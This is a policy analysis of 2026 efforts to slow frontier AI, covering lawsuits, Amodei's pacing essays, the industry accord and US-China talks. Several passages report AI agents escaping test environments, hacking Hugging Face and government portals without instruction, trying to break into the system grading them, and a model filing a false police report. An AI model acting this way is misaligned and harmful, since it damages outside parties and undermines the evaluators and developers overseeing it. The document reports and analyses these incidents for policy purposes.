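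The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
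- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This matters because a private plaintiff can use the law only after losing money or property.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. It also cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

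Courts regularly handle hacking cases, so the plaintiffs may find it easier to win limits on releasing unsafe agents than a halt to research. Even a complete victory would bind only five American developers, and MIRI estimates that this might give the world about six more months. When the suit became public, no court had ruled on the claims and the companies had not filed a response.

### Did the campaigns change anyone's position?

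OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites.

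The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than the campaigns, were the main cause. These pauses were also very different from the one the 2023 letter proposed, because one company stopped alone and would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Legal pressure may have contributed in September, when Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, but OpenAI had already paused once that summer without such a request.

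The campaigns have had more visible success with legislators. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting the prohibition. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They also asked courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). This is close to the conditional prohibition campaigners wanted, although it would apply to only one company.

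The federal government has not accepted the case for a halt. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes AI regulation more likely, but they may not support a ban on superintelligence.

Campaigners probably supplied much of the language these politicians now use, since they had been calling for a prohibition on superintelligence for almost a year before the Sanders bill. But the bill came only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. In early 2025, Amodei had told supporters of a pause that they should first produce convincing evidence of danger. The evidence that led the companies and some politicians to act in 2026 came mostly from the companies' own AI agents.

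## Company leaders call for a slower pace, 2026

In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought it was impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. On September 12, he published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, Puel (2026) called the essay a change of direction, though the commitments in it were modest. Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division had expressed support.

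### From January to September

In June, Anthropic argued in a statement on recursive self-improvement that developers should have the option of slowing down or pausing, but it did not offer to do so alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. For a pause to be meaningful, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

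The same month, Amodei wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had previously asked for little more than transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs, because nothing else had seemed possible. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws, had since shown that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now wanted models tested before release. He still saw cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, which The Decoder called Cold War logic. That week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model.

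According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for twenty days and restricted OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) described a summer of restrictions with few rules and little transparency. It also reported on a July letter that asked for tools to verify a slowdown and for every company to face the same rules at the same time.

In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The evaluation nonprofit METR published an investigation of the incident in late August.

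Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his posts, which said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 172 million views within nine days. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the risk above 10% within ten years. The Chinese blogger Wali Cunfu (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to Coxon by calling for lawful, verifiable coordination on the pace of powerful models. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned.

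### The case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that if nobody restrained this process, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. It did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

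Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known how to use the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

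This is a good argument for starting alignment research on agents later, but a weaker one against the 2023 letter as a whole. Its signers also wanted time to write rules and set up independent oversight. Amodei was asking for both in September 2026, and they would have been easier to introduce before the companies began preparing to sell shares to the public.

Pacing would give outside evaluators time to check new models while companies continued to train them. In a CBS interview the next day, Amodei also opposed a complete ban, because it would prevent the medical breakthroughs he expects from AI. *Anthropic's CEO on Slowing AI Research*, a Chinese article by Long, covers that interview.

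### Three steps

**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuous access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. It already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

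CBS asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-moving technology. Amodei answered that inspectors could tell companies what speed they could keep up with, and that this might help to set a limit. This gives a practical way to choose a number, which OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a yearly limit on capability growth lacked. But the limit would depend on how many inspectors there were and how thorough they chose to be.

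**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Xin Zhiyuan's *Dario Proposes a Three-Step Plan for a Global AI Speed Limit* (2026) describes a system of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break out of most ordinary test environments, its developer could not make it more capable without first showing that it was unlikely to escape or take over other machines. Companies might also limit computing power, training methods, or how quickly they used AI in their own research. Amodei wanted the government to apply such rules to every frontier company.

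**Global coordination.** The democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei distinguished four levels of agreement. The last column of the table below gives the main difficulty in checking each.

| Level | What governments would agree | What makes it hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To ban narrow, clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | A secret weapons program may need little computing power |
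| 2 | To test new models for dangers such as cyberattack before release | Each side has to trust the other's tests |
| 3 | To cap the speed of recursive self-improvement | It happens inside companies, where satellites cannot see it |
| 4 | To pause frontier development completely | Inspectors have to know what nearly all the advanced chips are doing |

The third level would address his main worry most directly, but it needs something like embedded evaluators in both countries. An American company can invite METR in without much political risk. It would be much harder for a Chinese company to give American evaluators the same access, or for an American company to give it to Chinese evaluators.

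### The lead still limits the slowdown

Amodei kept much of the entente strategy. He told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). In his essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

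These controls are part of the plan for slowing down. The Chinese commentary *Three Giants, Emergency Brake* (Gongfu Caijing, 2026) explains that Amodei still thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies carry on as before. After a year, the American companies have made only the progress that used to take them six months, so their lead is gone. They could slow down less sharply over a longer period, but they would still delay their own progress by a total of six months by the time they lost the lead.

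Amodei wants an extra year or two. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026), in *Amodei Wants to Make the Frontier Slowdown a Cage for Chinese AI*, puts China's best models three to six months behind America's. If he is right, the United States cannot gain that much time by slowing down alone without losing its lead. It may be able to slow down for somewhat longer than three to six months, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

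Amodei expected better-enforced controls to widen the lead significantly over three to five years, but he also feared that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. On that timetable, the danger would arrive well before most of the extra lead, so an agreement with China, or a willingness to give up some of the lead, would matter more than he acknowledged.

### What the other leaders supported

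Sam Altman agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also have independent evaluators with employee-like access. He added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for some weeks (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The week before, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

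Elon Musk, who had already signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote, "Dario is right." The statement did not commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis supported stricter safety standards, which would not necessarily slow development. None of the three named a limit on how fast his own company would improve its models.

Their support also met strong political opposition almost at once, when President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since. OpenAI later brought in outside assessors, so Altman kept at least the specific part of his promise.

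Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown.

### Objections

#### Companies should not police themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but does not trust the leading company to fix the problem. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of his argument, that banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish them, while METR can only publish what it finds. This is correct for voluntary evaluators, but Amodei also asked governments to make evaluators compulsory.

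Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to rule by a few companies. Trent thought pacing would protect the companies already ahead, and *Three Giants, Emergency Brake* added that ordinary startups could not afford resident evaluators and full compliance. A rule limited to the most capable models would avoid some of this, since it would not apply to most startups until their models caught up.

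David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected that these companies were the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. Anthropic answers that one company's restraint only changes who leads. That answer is less convincing when the heads of several leading companies say they want the same thing, although antitrust law is then an obstacle to an agreement.

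#### China has little reason to join

Hu Xijin believes that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the danger but also wants to hold back Chinese competitors whose models are nearly as good and much cheaper. Huxiu's *Behind America's AI Slowdown, Another Trap for China* (2026) predicts that China will lose either way. People will call it irresponsible if it refuses to slow down, and if it agrees, it may have to accept American tests and monitoring that lock in its disadvantage.

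They have identified a weakness in the offer. A common speed limit would keep China behind, and the chip controls would continue to push it further back. Washington could make the offer more attractive by easing the controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during negotiations.

The Anthropic CEO's language may also make cooperation harder. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objected to his calling China a "grave danger" while asking it to negotiate. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledged that the study did not test political leaders.

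In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It is unclear which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. Amodei can reply that careful companies would be more likely to keep control than careless ones, but that argument is about how developers behave, and American companies are not necessarily careful.

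#### Slowing down may not be enough

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race to superintelligence. He considers those practices still far from good enough. He also doubts that Anthropic needs to lead, because Amodei concedes that a company in second place can influence the others too.

Downes was not sure that the proposed measures matched the danger Amodei described, since an evaluator who reports an escape afterward has not prevented it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, proposing to start with a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It argues that the US government could do this with almost no preparation, then move to more precise rules that would cost less. The pause would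 bind every American company at once, which answers Anthropic's objection to stopping alone but not its objection about China.

### Antitrust law

Competing companies normally break antitrust law if they agree to hold back products, because customers then have less choice. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and told CBS that companies should discuss the pace of releases only with the government present. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

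On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. To win, they would have to show an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the more detailed talks that an actual limit on the pace of development would require.

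Rivals can probably share test methods with less antitrust risk than they can set a common release date. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of that risk, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

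### What the companies did

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR, and can redact confidential information or ask them to delay publication. The White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for other companies.

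These evaluators can see far more than outsiders could before, but Anthropic still has some control over what the public learns. METR reported in November that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a legitimate reason, particularly if the aim is to slow self-improvement, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

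Amodei published a second essay on November 30, proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Amodei also supported three bills on chip controls.

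Anthropic took some first steps voluntarily, which Yang (2026), in *Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Research, We Won't Stop Either*, lists:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027.
- It began moving more than 100 people from core research to safety, alignment and monitoring.
- It fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.
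- It began testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help to develop the next one.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as a 14-day wait. If a company normally takes 12 weeks to go from one model to the next and cannot start on the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 84 days to 98 and reduce the pace by about 14%. A 60-day wait would reduce it by about 42%, and a 90-day wait by about 52%. The real reductions would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

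Anthropic has a reason to wait less than 90 days, since a company that waited that long alone might lose its lead to one that did not. But the shorter wait is a much smaller sacrifice than the one Amodei says is necessary.

On November 9, three weeks before the second essay, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Pacing allows training and releases to continue, so these launches do not contradict what Amodei promised, but they make the slowdown hard to see from outside.

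In September, the analyst Gil Luria had suggested a stricter test, according to Phoenix's *AI Giants Want to Slow Down, but Wall Street and Trump Won't Agree* (2026). He said he would believe in the slowdown if Anthropic postponed its share offering or announced six months without pretraining, which is more than four times as long as a six-week delay.

On December 6, Amodei repeated that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. He said he would support a global pause if everyone could verify it, but he thought one very unlikely and a worldwide slowdown more realistic.

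### Why they asked for it in 2026

The companies' competitive positions had changed in the year before the essay, which could explain the timing. Karpf notes that Anthropic was now beating OpenAI and had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and a company in front has less to lose if everyone slows down. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also agreed. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI wanted relief from the cost of expansion and that Musk wanted time to catch up. These motives are possible, but a wish to protect a lead or catch up could explain almost any company's support for a slowdown, so the explanation needs evidence of what each company expected to gain.

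The planned share offerings are evidence both for and against a financial motive. A reputation for caution might appeal to some investors, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's offering. But investors initially disliked the idea of a slowdown. On the Monday after the essay, shares in SoftBank, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, fell 13%, and those of the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 4%. An executive who wanted only to raise AI share prices would probably have chosen another subject. OpenAI had less at stake that month because it had already postponed its own offering until the following year.

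The companies also had a new reason to want predictable rules. In June, the US government had shown that it could take a model off the market with little warning. A law with known tests would be easier to plan around. This may explain some of the companies' enthusiasm for regulation, but it would not explain a request to slow down.

Staff pressure probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content. Coxon had resigned only four days earlier, while Anthropic had set out conditions for a slowdown in June and OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Researchers are still hard to replace, and Coxon's public resignation reached so many people that staying silent was risky. Amodei told CBS that he and Coxon were saying the same thing. They largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon had also accused Anthropic of behaving irresponsibly.

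Alarm is the explanation for Amodei's change of position that best fits the evidence. He cited self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident when he changed his position, and both came before the change. OpenAI had also already stopped frontier training in August after its own model escaped a test. Since early 2025, Amodei had argued that a lead was valuable partly because a country could give up some of it for safety, so his change was partly a decision that the time had come to do so. So far Anthropic has given up only a few weeks of it.

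## Washington and Beijing in 2026: an incident channel without a slowdown

The last and hardest step in Amodei's plan was an agreement with China. Twelve days after he published it, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government announced any limit on how fast its companies could develop the technology.

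### Earlier contacts

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two delegations could exchange positions but would have struggled to work out how to test a model together.

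That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little, since neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to AI. The agreement restricted one use of AI but did not limit its development.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, first in Beijing in mid-May. A few days after that meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were now mainly responsible for the subject. The analysis predicted that the talks would turn toward export controls and rules for AI models. Trade negotiators meet often and can bargain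 over chips, but they are not specialists in AI safety.

The company leaders did not call for a slower pace until September, so they cannot have prompted the May agreement to talk. They may have had more influence on the incident channel. Just before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By then the companies had disclosed several cases of their AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems.

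### Two texts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House then published a fact sheet, and China published its own list of outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains China's list.

| | American text | Chinese text |
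|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but it does not appear in the Chinese text. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He uses it for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about machines far more intelligent than people.

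The two governments differed more in how they explained the agreement. Both texts promise a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness included "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages" (Wang Qi, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). That comes close to rejecting dominance altogether. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Washington had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

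### What an incident channel could do

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing can see where the attack came from, but not whether anyone ordered it. They think there is a 40% chance that it was deliberate. They expect Washington to call 90% of the time after an accident, and 50% of the time after a deliberate attack, in order to disguise it. If Washington calls, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

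(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 27%.

If Washington does not call, the chance rises to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

These numbers are invented, but they show two weaknesses. If a guilty government is as likely to call as an innocent one, a call is not evidence of innocence. The caller would have to offer other evidence, such as the agent's logs, and a company may not want a rival country to see them.

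The channel's other weakness is that a government's silence looks like guilt even when the government does not know what happened. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. If American officials heard about an attack on China that late, they could not warn Beijing in time. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

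An incident channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Why both governments distrusted a slowdown

Trump called the idea of slowing AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

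Both complaints have some basis, because China would catch up if only American companies slowed down, and would stay behind if both countries slowed equally under the existing chip controls. Neither government publicly proposed easing the controls in return for inspections. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

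### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six company executives signed a short accord on AI safety. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The others were Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise "four layers of controls and audits":

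1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. **An internal audit team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls.
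4. **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards "as model capabilities advance", which assumes that progress will continue. The four layers do not limit training, computing power or the use of AI in AI research, and they set no level of risk at which a company must stop. They also do not require companies to publish their audits or to report incidents to the government, and the channel with China would need those reports.

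The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but set no date for doing so.

The accord includes a weaker form of the first step in Amodei's plan, since it does not require an outside auditor to have the continuous, employee-like access he wanted. It also leaves out his limits on unchecked progress. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

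The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The third and fourth layers might catch this kind of failure, because an outside auditor or an independent director has less reason to protect a product launch. But if the company ignored them too, the accord would not let them fine it or stop the launch.

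### From New York to Shenzhen

China continued to ask for more than a dialogue. On October 23 Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not ask for slower development.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, explained the American aims in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reports.

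Exchanging test methods is a step toward the second of Amodei's four levels of agreement, under which both countries would test new models before release. Bessent's version is much weaker because neither country would have to run the tests or act on a bad result. It could still be worth having, because a method that helps a Chinese company notice that its model can escape a test environment also makes Americans safer, and sharing it need not reveal how to build a better model.

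Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation, but it did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

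The most concrete result was Bessent's statement to CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it may require less. In 2024 the two governments spoke of human *control*. The new wording is that a person be *involved*, which could mean only approving a list of targets that an AI had chosen. Bessent also referred first to "any" military decision and then only to "major" operations. These differences would matter in a crisis, when an officer might have seconds to approve an AI's recommendation. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

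It is unclear whether the promised session of the AI dialogue took place. The Korea Times had taken the November "exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting. If that reading is right, the two governments kept their promise, since the leaders discussed AI. But they also had to cover trade and Iran in the same hour, which left little time for the detailed comparison of test methods that Bessent had described.

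### The chip rule

A new American export rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

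The effect on China could be large. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would reduce the rate of releases far more than Anthropic's 14-day wait would. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate, and it may find other chips. Even so, the government action most likely to slow a frontier developer that autumn targeted only China and was meant to preserve the US lead.

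Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and he said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China developed its own chips.

By early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. Lawmakers were waiting for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the latest American curbs would test the improvement in relations.

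### A first step or managed rivalry?

On one reading, the two countries have begun to restrain themselves. AI was on the agenda at all three meetings, and the subjects expanded from a general dialogue to incidents, testing and military decisions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in September but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a possible way to stop disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly might also learn enough about each other's laboratories to design inspections later.

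The other reading, that two rivals want to avoid accidents while they compete, explains more of what they did. Trump rejected global rules, Bessent wanted to keep the American lead, and Washington tightened its chip controls during the talks. China asked for rules but did not offer to limit its own training runs, and it kept building its own chip industry.

The Cold War hotline offers some support for both readings. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. The hotline reduced the danger of a misunderstanding without stopping the arms race. The two countries later limited their missiles, once satellites allowed each to count the other's launchers, but satellites cannot yet measure AI capabilities.

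A working incident channel would not show whether Washington and Beijing are choosing cooperation over dominance, since determined competitors would want one too. It would be stronger evidence of cooperation if one side gave up some of its lead or secrecy.

| Would suggest restraint | Would suggest managed rivalry |
|---|---|
| Washington offers to ease chip controls in return for inspections | Trump supports stricter controls in the defense bill and offers China nothing in return |
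| Both countries delay models that fail agreed tests | They exchange test methods, but each company decides alone what to release |
| They agree on a limit to the speed of AI self-improvement | They agree only on how to use AI, not on how to develop it |
| Outside experts can check that people control military decisions | Each government decides for itself what human involvement means |

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapses, the officials responsible for the AI talks will also be fighting over tariffs. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it might suspend the AI talks as well.

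## Do measured trends explain the changes of position?

People usually explain these changes of position in one of four ways: powerful AI came closer, AI began to speed up its own development, China caught up, or the companies' interests changed. If an explanation is right, something measurable should have changed before people changed their positions. Several company leaders turned toward cooperation in 2023, toward dominance in 2024 and toward restraint in 2026. A trend that ran in one direction throughout cannot explain both reversals unless its effect changed.

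### When experts expected powerful AI

The longest series comes from surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares all three. A separate survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a slightly looser definition, "every or almost every task".

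Two forecasts from 2026 concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's estimate of when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

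| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | AI researchers | Almost the same | 2060 |
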